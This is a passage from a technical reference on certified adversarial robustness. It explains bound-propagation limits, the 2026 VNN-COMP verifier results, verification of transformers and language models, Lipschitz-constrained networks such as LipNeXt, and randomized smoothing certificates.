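| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Seven-layer | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
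| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wider | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

TinyImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy is about 35 per cent, while the best adversarially trained networks keep roughly 75 per cent under attack. Those networks also classify over 93 per cent of unaltered images correctly, compared with about 57 per cent for the certified networks. Some of the gap under attack comes from robust predictions that the verifier could not prove, but it left very few images unsettled at 8/255, so most of the certified networks' shortfall is a real lack of accuracy or robustness.

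At 2/255 the wider network appears less robust, but the comparison is inconclusive. If all its unsettled images are safe, its true robust accuracy is 74.61 per cent, compared with at most 72.62 per cent for the narrower network. Ladner and colleagues call verification a "major computational bottleneck" for this kind of training, since better robustness is of little use if proving it takes too much computation.

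### What single-unit bounds can't capture

Training can't remove every weakness of a bounding method. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes a theorem that, for any continuous function, some neural network both approximates it and has nearly exact interval bounds. This extends the result that neural networks can approximate any continuous function. But the construction may need a number of units that grows exponentially with the size of the input region, and the theorem gives no way to learn such a network from data.

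In contrast, Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) that for any network that classifies just three points, some true robustness claim about those points can't be proved with intervals. A network can still be nearly exact under intervals, but not exact for every claim.

Linear bounds have a limit of their own, because they usually enclose each ReLU separately. Take the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1, which a network can compute as

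max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

The difference x − y lies between −1 and 1, so the best straight upper line for the ReLU is (x − y + 1)/2. The upper limit on the maximum of x and y becomes (x + y + 1)/2, which is 1.5 when both inputs are 1, while the true limit is 1. Choosing different slopes or solving the relaxed problem exactly doesn't reduce this gap.

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader et al., 2024) proved that rewriting the network doesn't help either, because no ReLU network computes this maximum in a form that single-unit bounds capture exactly. Splitting solves the problem, since the maximum is x when x is larger and y when y is larger. Cutting planes that link several units can also overcome this limitation. Both methods take more time, which is one reason the strongest verifiers combine fast bounds with a limited amount of splitting.

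### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared verifiers at VNN-COMP, an annual competition, since 2020. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and all verifiers run on machines of equal cost. In 2026, a verifier earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and nothing for an unsettled question, and it lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The regular track had 3,373 questions in 24 test sets.

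α,β-CROWN came first with 3,164 questions settled: 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came a close second with 1,947 proofs and 1,161 counterexamples. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it had no wrong answers on the regular track. Its methods include bound propagation, zonotopes and branch and bound, and so overlap heavily with those of older tools.

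SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, runs PGD to look for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without any splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 per cent as many as the winner, α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27 per cent as many. Counterexamples were usually easy to find when they existed, and most of the extra effort in α,β-CROWN went into proving that there were none.

Attacks are unreliable, though, when someone has hidden the counterexamples. The SoundnessBench test set contains synthetic problems with violations that PGD is unlikely to find. SuperSimple found none of these violations, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

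Eight tools gave wrong answers or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 such results, which its developer blames partly on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. These counts combine false proofs with faulty counterexamples, so they don't show how often each tool gave a false proof. SobolBox sometimes reports a proof after only sampling outputs, and its developer acknowledges that such reports are unsound.

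The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted inputs slightly outside the permitted region to allow for rounding, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. In 2026, inputs had to satisfy the original limits exactly, and the organisers recomputed the outputs with a fixed program. If an output missed the violation threshold by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but its answer couldn't count against another tool's proof.

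### Network size and difficulty

Four test sets show what the winning tool could do with image classifiers:

| Test set | Network parameters | Input values | Questions | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
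| Vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The VGG-16 result shows that the software can handle a standard ImageNet classifier about 36 times as large as the largest of the other networks. It doesn't give a certified accuracy for ImageNet. The 18 questions range from changing a single pixel to changing all of them, and a one-pixel change leaves most of the network's behaviour almost fixed.

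On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the proposers removed every image that basic CROWN could verify. The networks had been trained with CROWN, so this probably removed many images. The proposers kept some images with known adversarial examples, about 18 per cent on CIFAR-100, to catch unsound tools. The 200 images, of which 127 were proved, were therefore deliberately chosen to be difficult, and the share of proofs among all test images could be much higher or lower.

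The vision transformers are tiny, with two or three layers, and classify only about 60 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The perturbation radius is only one grey level, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 questions unsettled. Here too, the proposers had removed the easy proofs and almost every image on which a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts succeeded.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. Because so few known counterexamples are left, a false proof would be very hard to expose, and the proposers warn that this version of the test may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT proved only 35 properties on CIFAR-100 and gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. Unless someone checks the proofs, ACT's perfect score is weaker evidence than α,β-CROWN's 123. The organisers eventually want to require every verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check.

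### Transformers and language models

A transformer's attention layers are hard to bound because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input. If a lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic bounds a × a between −1 and 1, but the true range is 0 to 1. Attention adds up many such products and passes the results through softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to 1. Each bound adds some error, and later layers magnify it.

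For text, choosing the set of inputs is a further problem. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model may have to try every allowed text, so practical proofs need a set with structure the verifier can use. Researchers have tried several such sets.

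Lists of synonyms are the most direct case. For each word in a sentence, the verifier builds a box around the embeddings of that word and all its permitted replacements, where an embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. It then bounds the network's output over all the boxes in a single calculation, which covers every combination of replacements, including all 95 trillion in the earlier 20-word example. The boxes also contain points that correspond to no word, so a proof can fail because of an input that no text could produce.

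*Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework that uses such certificates to show, for example, that a model treats people fairly when wording changes. Most such methods allow only replacements that keep the text the same length. Inserting or deleting a word shifts all the later words to new positions, which changes many more of the network's inputs.

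The safeNLP test set in the 2026 competition covers freer rewording. It includes tasks such as detecting whether a user is asking if a chatbot is human. Its designers produced variants of the inputs with typos, changed words and paraphrases. An existing language model turned each variant into a list of numbers, which the designers reduced to 30. The verifier then had to prove that a small classifier gives the same label throughout the smallest box containing all the variants, or find a counterexample. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples.

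These proofs cover only the small classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the language model that supplies its inputs. Many counterexamples may be points in the box that no sentence produces, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch between regions and sentence meaning the "embedding gap", and in *NLP verification* (2025) they propose ways to measure it and to choose regions that fit meaning better.

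*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) concludes that in full-size language models, errors accumulate so much across attention layers that the bounds are usually too loose to be informative. Some researchers have therefore started with parts of GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose 124 million parameters make it very small by current standards.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to prove claims about a model's inner workings, such as which token receives the most attention. It uses a form of zonotope that can represent products exactly in some transformer designs. The method can start from any set of perturbations that such a zonotope can describe, whereas interval bounds and CROWN start from a box with a separate range for each value.

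The method also uses layer normalization, which rescales a list of d values so that their squares add up to d. No value can then exceed √(d − 1), or about 28 for GPT-2, before the network applies its learned scaling. This stops the bounds from growing without limit from layer to layer, but a range from −28 to 28 is far too wide to settle most questions.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) avoids most of the looseness by checking an explicit list of prompts one at a time. With a fixed prompt, the on-off pattern of the units is known and the rest of the calculation is exact. If the perturbation affects only the model's final internal state, and no normalization follows, the chosen token y stays ahead of every other token t exactly when

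margin over t > ε · ‖u_y − u_t‖₁,

where u_y and u_t are the weights that turn the final state into scores for the two tokens, and ‖ ‖₁ adds up the absolute values. The condition is as tight as possible, but it doesn't cover changes to the prompt, which would affect every earlier layer.

Speed is less of an obstacle for single blocks. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that the verifier CORA took a median of about 1.4 minutes per text sample and block on open language models, including GPT-2, using a laptop's graphics processor. Connecting the blocks without losing precision is harder. *ZonoGPT* (2026), by Duong, Le and Nguyen, attempts to design set representations for large GPT models.

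## Proof by limiting the network's sensitivity

Bounding a network's outputs takes a new calculation for every image, but someone who knows the network's Lipschitz constant L can certify an image from the scores the network already computes. In ordinary networks, L is too large compared with the margins for these certificates to be useful, so researchers design networks whose constant is at most 1.

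### From margin to radius

Suppose the scores have Lipschitz constant L under the ℓ2 norm, and class y leads the next class by a margin M at input x. No perturbation shorter than

M/(L√2)

can then change the label. The proof takes three steps:

1. A perturbation δ changes the list of scores by some list of changes c, and by the definition of L, ‖c‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂.
2. The lead of class y over any rival j changes by c_y − c_j. For any two numbers, (a − b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²), so the lead can shrink by at most √2 · ‖c‖₂.
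3. The lead was at least M, so it is still at least M − √2 · L‖δ‖₂, which is positive as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than M/(L√2).

For example, suppose L = 1 and the two leading scores are 0.9 and 0.4, a margin of 0.5. The smallest change that makes them tie lowers the first by 0.25 and raises the second by 0.25, which moves the list of scores by √(0.25² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.35. With L = 1, the scores can't move farther than the input does, so the input must move by at least 0.35. This certifies the image at 36/255 (0.14) and 72/255 (0.28), but not at 108/255 (0.42).

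The calculation needs one run of the network and no search. It assumes that the program's value of L is correct, and some certifiers have used incorrect values.

### Why ordinary networks get useless certificates

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an upper limit on L, because each layer acts on the output of the one before it. A ReLU layer has a constant of 1, and a weight matrix's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a list of numbers.

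In the two-pixel network from the start of this reference, each of the two weight matrices can stretch a change in its input by up to a factor of 3, so the product is 9. The true constant is about 6.95. The first matrix stretches most when the two pixels change by equal and opposite amounts, which spreads the change evenly over both hidden units. The second matrix stretches by 3 only when the change is entirely in the second hidden unit, so no input change is tripled by both. With a margin of 0.2, the product gives a certified radius of 0.0157 and the true constant gives 0.0203, while the nearest tie is at 0.0233.

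This small loss compounds with depth. AlexNet's eight layer bounds multiply to about 793,000, so even a margin of 10 would certify a radius of only 0.000009. Residual networks add each block's input to the output of its layers, so the limit for a block is 1 plus the combined constant of those layers, as Luo and colleagues show. A ResNet-56 has 27 blocks. If the layers in each block had a combined constant of only 1, the limit for all the blocks together would be 2²⁷, or about 134 million.

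A better estimate of L would help, though computing L exactly is NP-hard. But ordinary networks really are steep. On one photograph, the ResNet-56 that Brau and colleagues examined lost its whole margin of 10.2 within a distance of about 0.07. That is half of 36/255, so no valid method could certify the photograph at 36/255 for that network. The same photograph could be certified at 0.24 for a network built to have L = 1, even though that network's margin was only about 0.34.

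In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) keep the ordinary network and refuse suspicious inputs instead. If an attacker moves an image across the boundary with a perturbation of length at most ε, the altered image's margin is at most √2 · Lε. A detector that refuses every input with a margin up to that limit therefore catches every successful attack of that size. When L is known, the detector applies the same certificate, because it answers only when the input is certified at ε.

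For an ordinary network, the steepness near each input has to be estimated, and the guarantee holds only where the estimate is high enough. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, the detectors refused every adversarial example in the tests, and 62 to 82 per cent of the examples were both refused and formally certified. But at a radius of 0.5, one detector also refused 93.6 per cent of unaltered images. Training the network against attacks beforehand reduced this to 32.2 per cent.

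### Weight matrices that preserve length

Setting L to 1 is only a convention. Doubling every score doubles both L and the margins, so the certified radius stays the same.

To keep the product at 1, every layer needs a constant of at most 1. But if each layer shrank differences between inputs by a tenth, only 3 per cent of a difference would survive 32 layers, and the margins would be tiny. Designers therefore prefer orthogonal matrices, which satisfy WᵀW = I. These rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, so differences don't shrink, and the product of the layers' constants is a much tighter limit. Ordinary training steps don't keep a matrix orthogonal, and researchers have three ways to deal with this.

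One way to push a weight matrix W towards orthogonality is to add a penalty to the training loss, proportional to the squared size of WᵀW − I. With a suitable step size, each step on the penalty alone replaces every stretching factor s of the matrix by s(3 − s²)/2. A factor of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. In practice there is time for only a few such steps after each weight update, and the classification loss keeps moving the matrix away from orthogonality. The matrix ends up close to orthogonal, but a proof also needs a bound on the remaining error.

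Reparameterisation avoids this by training a different set of numbers θ, which can take any values, and converting them to an orthogonal matrix by a fixed formula. A common formula is W = exp(θ − θᵀ), where exp is the matrix exponential. For a 2 × 2 matrix, θ − θᵀ contains a single free number a, and W is the rotation by angle a, which is orthogonal for every a. The drawback is that the program must evaluate the formula and differentiate through it for every layer at every training step.

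Manifold optimisation trains W itself but moves it only along the surface (the manifold) of orthogonal matrices. In the 2 × 2 case, the program would turn the current rotation by a small extra angle. Hu and colleagues use this method in LipNeXt. Because each turn is small, they replace the exponential, which takes a lot of computation, with the first terms of its series, I + A + A²/2. For a turn of 0.03 radians in a plane, this approximation stretches lengths by about one part in ten million. These errors build up over many thousands of steps, so the program resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one once per pass through the data.

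Convolutions, which apply the same small grid of weights at every position in an image, are harder to constrain. Some methods convert the image to frequencies, where a convolution becomes a separate matrix multiplication for each frequency, but this requires two Fourier transforms per layer. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its grid has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the image and, if the weight is −1, flips the sign of every value.

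LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions. Each block mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts a sixteenth of them by one pixel in each of four directions, and mixes them again. Without the shifts, the network can't combine information from neighbouring pixels, and its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0 to 62.2 per cent.

### Activations and losses

ReLU works in the proof because its slope never exceeds 1, but it discards every negative value. As a result, some simple functions can't be computed at full scale when every step must have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. For example, |x| is normally computed by adding ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Mapping x to the pair (x, −x) has a Lipschitz constant of √2, and so does adding the two results. Scaling both constants down to 1 gives |x|/2, which halves the margin.

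Networks with L = 1 therefore use activations that preserve the gradient's length. A popular one, MaxMin, groups the values into pairs and puts the larger value in each pair first. LipNeXt takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. Both activations only reorder values or flip their signs, so they don't shorten the gradient.

These layers make certificates valid but not necessarily large, because a network could classify every training image correctly with margins close to zero. The training loss therefore has to reward wide margins. A common way is to subtract a fixed amount from the correct class's score before computing the loss. For a target radius of 36/255, the amount is √2 × 36/255 ≈ 0.2, and the loss is low only if the correct class's score is still well ahead of the others after the subtraction. Another loss adds an extra "don't know"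 class whose score is the runner-up's plus √2 · Lε. The image has a certificate at ε exactly when the extra class doesn't have the highest score.

Prach and Lampert show how much the loss matters. They designed one architecture and trained it with different losses. One version reached 93.2 per cent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and another reached 61.7 per cent certified accuracy at 36/255.

### Current results

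In the table below, AOL and BRONet are earlier networks with L = 1. All figures are for CIFAR-10 and come from Hu and colleagues. "Generated data" means that the training set also included pictures made by an image generator.

| Network | Parameters | Generated data | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
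| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The largest network is nearly as accurate on clean images as the best adversarially trained ones, and 81.7 per cent of test images are provably safe. But the radii are small. Even a change of 108/255, spread evenly across the image, shifts each value by less than two grey levels.

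On ImageNet, a LipNeXt network with 2 billion parameters has 57.0 per cent clean accuracy and 41.2 per cent certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. Hu and colleagues trained another network of the same size for a radius of 1. It has 41.0 per cent clean accuracy and 22.4 per cent certified accuracy at that radius, where the earlier network they compare it with has 14.2 per cent. The first network's clean accuracy is still almost 22 points below that of the best adversarially trained ImageNet network in the earlier table of records.

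LipNeXt, from January 2026, is the newest image classification design that Brau and colleagues discuss in their October 2026 tutorial. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) describes a later hybrid that adds randomness inside the layers, so the program has to average the scores over many runs. The hybrid's overall constant is at most 2, so a given margin certifies half the distance it would with a constant of 1.

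### More parameters or more data

Hu and colleagues tested LipNeXt at different sizes on 400 of the ImageNet classes, at a radius of 1. Making a 32-layer network four times as wide, which multiplies its parameters by about 16, raised certified accuracy from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent. Increasing the depth from 8 layers to 64 raised it from 22.4 to 26.9 per cent, and doubling the depth again to 128 layers didn't help. On the full ImageNet, going from 1 to 2 billion parameters added about one point at either radius.

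LipNeXt's main advantage is making large networks practical. On the same hardware, a pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt network with a billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for a BRONet with 86 million. The two designs are closer in accuracy at equal size. With about 65 million parameters and no generated data, LipNeXt leads BRONet on CIFAR-10 by 0.6 points at 36/255 and 3.4 points at 108/255. On ImageNet, a BRONet trained with generated data reached 40.7 per cent at 36/255, half a point below a LipNeXt network that had over twenty times as many parameters but no generated data.

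On a small dataset, making a network larger can lower its certified accuracy. Without generated data, increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy on clean images and at 36/255 but lowered it at the two larger radii. This is robust overfitting, which also occurs in adversarial training. Adding generated data raised the larger network's certified accuracy by 6.0 points at 36/255 and 11.6 points at 108/255.

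To measure the effect of data, Prach and Lampert trained networks with L = 1 on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes. They made proportionally more passes over the smaller subsets so that every network had the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the data added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy at 36/255. More computation on the same data helped much less, and its benefit shrank as computation increased.

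If each doubling of the data added 5 points of accuracy, another 20 points would take 16 times as much data. The actual requirement would probably be higher, because the gains must shrink as accuracy approaches 100 per cent, and they are already shrinking on MNIST.

### Are these networks too weak?

A classifier only has to put its boundary in the right place, so a network with L = 1 may be able to represent a good one even though it can't represent every function. For example, it can't represent x² where x is above 0.5, because the slope there is greater than 1. The lost accuracy may therefore have another cause.

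For two classes, the limit on steepness doesn't rule out any classifier, so if a robust classifier exists, a function with L = 1 can represent it exactly. For any classifier with a decision boundary, the score can be the distance to that boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving the input by some distance can't change this score by more than that distance, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The score also gives each input a certified radius equal to its true distance from the boundary.

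Whether networks built from the permitted layers can compute such a function is a separate matter. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, prove that some can. Their residual layers have the form

x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b), with τ between 0 and 2/‖W‖²,

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. The minus sign keeps the constant at 1, where an ordinary residual block could reach 2. With a single input, W = 1, b = 0 and τ = 2, the layer computes x − 2ReLU(x) = −|x|. The shortcut thus restores the half of |x| that constrained ReLU layers lose. With two inputs and suitable weights, the same kind of layer puts them in order, as MaxMin does.

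The proof needs sorting because sorting two values gives their maximum and minimum. Suppose a family of functions with L = 1 contains the maximum and minimum of any two of its members. Suppose also that, for any two inputs and any pair of output values that the limit on steepness allows, some member takes those values at those inputs. Then one can match a target function at pairs of points and combine the matches by taking maxima and minima, until the result is as close to the target as desired everywhere. The theorem covers every target with one output and L = 1 on a closed, bounded region. An earlier theorem by Anil and colleagues does the same for networks that sort their values, though Brau and colleagues caution that it doesn't carry over immediately to the ℓ2 norm.

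A classifier with ten classes has ten outputs. Brau and colleagues describe the case of several outputs as unknown, while Murari and colleagues state that their result extends to it. The disagreement matters little in practice, because one could use a separate one-output network for each class, each with a constant of 1. The lead of one class over another could then shrink at a rate of at most 2 instead of √2, so the certified radius would be M/2, about 30 per cent smaller.

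The theorems allow networks of any size, so they don't show that a network of practical size is large enough. Prach and Lampert tested this by training on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 passes without the usual random alterations to the images. A simple fully connected network with L = 1 then had almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images, even at a radius of 1. On test images it did far worse at every radius. These networks are therefore expressive enough for their training data but generalize poorly. The law of robustness doesn't address generalization, since it concerns only how smoothly a network can fit the data it was trained on.

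Prach and Lampert also found a likely reason why robust networks generalize worse. They split CIFAR-10 images into 3,072 components, ordered by how much the images vary along each one.

| Components kept | Share of the variation | Test accuracy of an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 | about 72% | about 43% |
| All but the first 512 | about 2% | about 85% |
| Last 1,024 | 0.02% | about 39% |

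Most of the variation helps little in recognising new images, but an ordinary network can reach 85 per cent accuracy from components that hardly vary. A robust network can't rely on those components. If two classes differ by only 0.05 along some direction, a score with L = 1 can differ by at most 0.05 between them. An attacker can erase that difference with a perturbation smaller than the certified radius.

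In a further test, they kept only the first 16 components and those after the 512th. The ordinary network still reached 86 per cent accuracy, but a network with L = 1 reached only 35 per cent robust accuracy. This resembles their artificial example, in which the large features are hard to learn from and a tiny one makes the answer obvious. It also fits the theory that ordinary networks use predictive patterns that people don't see. Robust networks have to learn from the harder part of the data, which would explain why extra images help them so much.

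### Attention has no finite constant

LipNeXt shifts its channels instead of using attention, the central operation in transformers, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. An attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights depend on products of tokens, so they become extremely sensitive to changes in the input when the tokens are large.

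Suppose the layer receives three tokens, each a single number: 0, s and −s. If all learned weights equal 1, the first output is an average of the tokens, with each token weighted in proportion to exp(first token × that token). When the first token moves slightly away from 0, its output changes at a rate of (1 + 2s²)/3. This rate is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100, and it grows without limit as s increases.

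Pixel values are limited, so the constant is finite over all possible images, but the available bounds on it are very loose. Luo and colleagues cite one that contains the factor n(n + 1), where n is the number of tokens. For an image cut into 64 patches, this factor is 4,160. Layer normalization, another standard part of transformers, adds to the problem because it rescales small differences to a fixed size. It turns (0.001, −0.001) into roughly (1, −1), so swapping the two tiny values changes the output to roughly (−1, 1).

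Researchers have proposed several replacements for standard transformer components. One computes attention weights from squared distances between tokens instead of products. This gives a finite Lipschitz constant, but the bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer. LipsFormer replaces each component. It compares tokens by the angle between them, normalizes by subtracting the average without rescaling, and gives each residual branch a limited weight.

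Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, change the attention layer so that it subtracts a small multiple η of the weighted average from the token. This is a step downhill on a bowl-shaped function, and a short enough step never moves two points farther apart. In the three-token example, the longest permitted step is η = 2/s². Suppose the context stays at 0, s and −s, and only the copy of the first token that the layer is updating moves away from 0. The output then changes at a rate of −1/3 for any s.

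The constant of 1 applies only when the context stays fixed. For changes to the context, Furuya and colleagues prove only that some finite constant exists. They also show that these transformers can approximate any function with the same two limits on its sensitivity. So far, the practical benefit of such designs has been more stable training. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

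### Counting edits instead of grey levels

The certificate requires only a distance between inputs and a limit on how fast the scores change with that distance, so it can also work for text. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) applies it to edit distance, counted in characters. If each edit can change the lead of one class over another by at most G, a text with a lead of M keeps its label for at least M/G edits, rounded down. For example, a lead of 0.9 with G = 0.4 certifies two edits.

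The difficulty is finding G. Inside the network, a text is a sequence of vectors instead of characters, and an insertion shifts everything after it. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore use a related distance for sequences of vectors, in which dropping a vector costs its length and replacing it costs its distance from the new one. They then multiply three kinds of factor:

- the most that one edit can change the sequence of character vectors,
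- a limit for each convolutional layer, found by adding up the sizes of its weight matrices,
- the distance between the final weights of the two classes.

The network sums its features over all positions before it computes the scores, so a shift alone does not change the scores. The researchers keep the constants at 1 during training, as they do for images.

Trying every edited text quickly becomes impractical as the number of allowed edits grows. A text of 200 characters from an alphabet of 60 has about 24,000 single-edit variants and roughly 300 million double-edit ones. The Lipschitz certificate takes one run of the network, and in tests it was between ten thousand and ten million times as fast as earlier methods.

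The guarantees are still weak. On AG-News, a collection of news articles in four topics, the method certified 38.80 per cent of articles against one character edit and 13.93 per cent against two. Replacing "film" with "movie" takes five edits, so even the two-edit certificates don't cover that harmless change. The method covers small convolutional networks that read one character at a time, not transformers.

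## Proof by averaging over random noise

Bound propagation and Lipschitz certificates both work from a network's weights, so they depend on how the network is built. Randomized smoothing needs only the labels that a network gives to noisy copies of an image. It relies on networks tolerating random perturbations much better than chosen ones. The method replaces the network's single answer with a majority vote over these labels, and a clear majority proves that no small perturbation can change the result of the vote. Other researchers had proved weaker guarantees before *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the exact guarantee for normally distributed noise.

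### From votes to a radius

Let f be any classifier. The smoothed classifier g gives an image x the label that f gives most often to x plus noise, where the noise adds an independent, normally distributed number with standard deviation σ to every value. A program certifies g at x as follows:

1. Make 100 noisy copies of x, run f on each and note the most common label, A.
2. Make a fresh batch of 10,000 or 100,000 noisy copies and count how many of them f labels A.
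3. From this count, compute a lower limit p on the true probability of A. The limit may be too high with probability at most α, usually 0.001.
4. If p is above one half, report the label A with the certified ℓ2 radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the mean a threshold must be for a normally distributed value to fall below it with probability p. With σ = 0.5, a lower limit of 0.90 gives a radius of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, and a lower limit of 0.99 gives 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16.

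The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. A standard deviation of 0.5 is about 128 grey levels per value, and on an ImageNet crop the noise vector has a length of about 194.

### The worst case is a flat boundary

Perturbing x by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The certificate has to hold for every f that gives the label A to a share p of the original cloud, so the proof considers the f for which that share falls the most when the cloud moves.

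The move changes the probability of each noisy image by a factor that depends only on the image's position along the direction of δ. Images far behind x become much less likely, and images far ahead become much more likely. The most harmful f therefore gives the label A to every image up to a certain point along this direction and another label to every image past it. Its decision boundary is a flat surface at right angles to δ.

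Along any single direction, the noise is just one normally distributed number with standard deviation σ. For a share p of the cloud to lie behind the boundary, the boundary must be at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the cloud moves towards it by ‖δ‖, the share that still gets the label A is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a normally distributed value lies less than t standard deviations above its mean. This share falls to one half when ‖δ‖ = σΦ⁻¹(p), the point at which the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, a perturbation of length 1 can reduce the vote for A from 99 to 63 per cent at worst, so A still wins.

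Cohen and colleagues also prove that p and σ alone can't justify a larger radius, because f might be this flat-boundary classifier. They cite a later result that connects the method to Lipschitz certificates. If p(x) is the true probability of a class at x, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. Smoothing any network, however steep, therefore produces a score with a known limit on its steepness.

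### How many votes a radius needs

Even a unanimous vote can't show that p equals 1. If the true probability of A is p, all n votes will be for A with probability pⁿ, so the highest lower limit on p that the program can report is α^(1/n). For 100,000 votes and α = 0.001, this limit is about 0.99993, which certifies a radius of 3.81σ.

| Votes, all for one class | Largest certified radius | With σ = 0.5 |
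|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

A classifier that gives every image the same label is robust at any distance, but 100,000 votes would still certify it only to 3.81σ.

The number of votes matters less when the vote is less one-sided. If 99 per cent of 100,000 votes are for A, the radius is less than 2 per cent smaller than it would be if the probability were known exactly. With the same share of 1,000 votes, it falls from 1.16 to about 0.99.

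### Whose guarantee it is

The certificate applies to the voting classifier g. The original network f may still mislabel a perturbed image when it runs once, so a system that relies on the certificate has to take a vote every time it classifies an image. An ordinary prediction needs fewer votes than a certificate. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify an image with 100,000 votes and 0.15 seconds to predict a label with 100 votes.

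With so few votes, there is often no clear winner. The program abstained on 12 per cent of ImageNet images with 100 votes and on 1 per cent with 10,000. An attacker can also cause abstentions, because a perturbation just inside the certified radius may leave A with barely more than half the votes.

The certificate also holds only with a stated probability. With α = 0.001, the program returns a radius that is too large in at most one run in a thousand, so certifying 10,000 images could produce up to ten false certificates on average. These errors come from the random noise the program happens to draw. A valid radius covers every perturbation within it, whichever one the attacker chooses.

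Hu and colleagues consider even this rate unacceptable where security is critical, and they object that reducing it takes many more votes. But the number of votes grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a billion while keeping the ceiling at 3.81σ takes three times as many. The more serious problem is that the method already needs tens of thousands of votes, while a Lipschitz certificate takes one run of the network.

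### Removing the noise before classifying

The proof holds for any f, but a network trained only on clean images mislabels most very noisy ones, so little can be certified. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained f on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead keeps an ordinary classifier and puts a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of it. For a standard 50-layer ImageNet classifier, this raised certified accuracy at a radius of 127/255 from 4 per cent to 31 per cent, or to 33 per cent with full access to the classifier. The proof still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together count as f.

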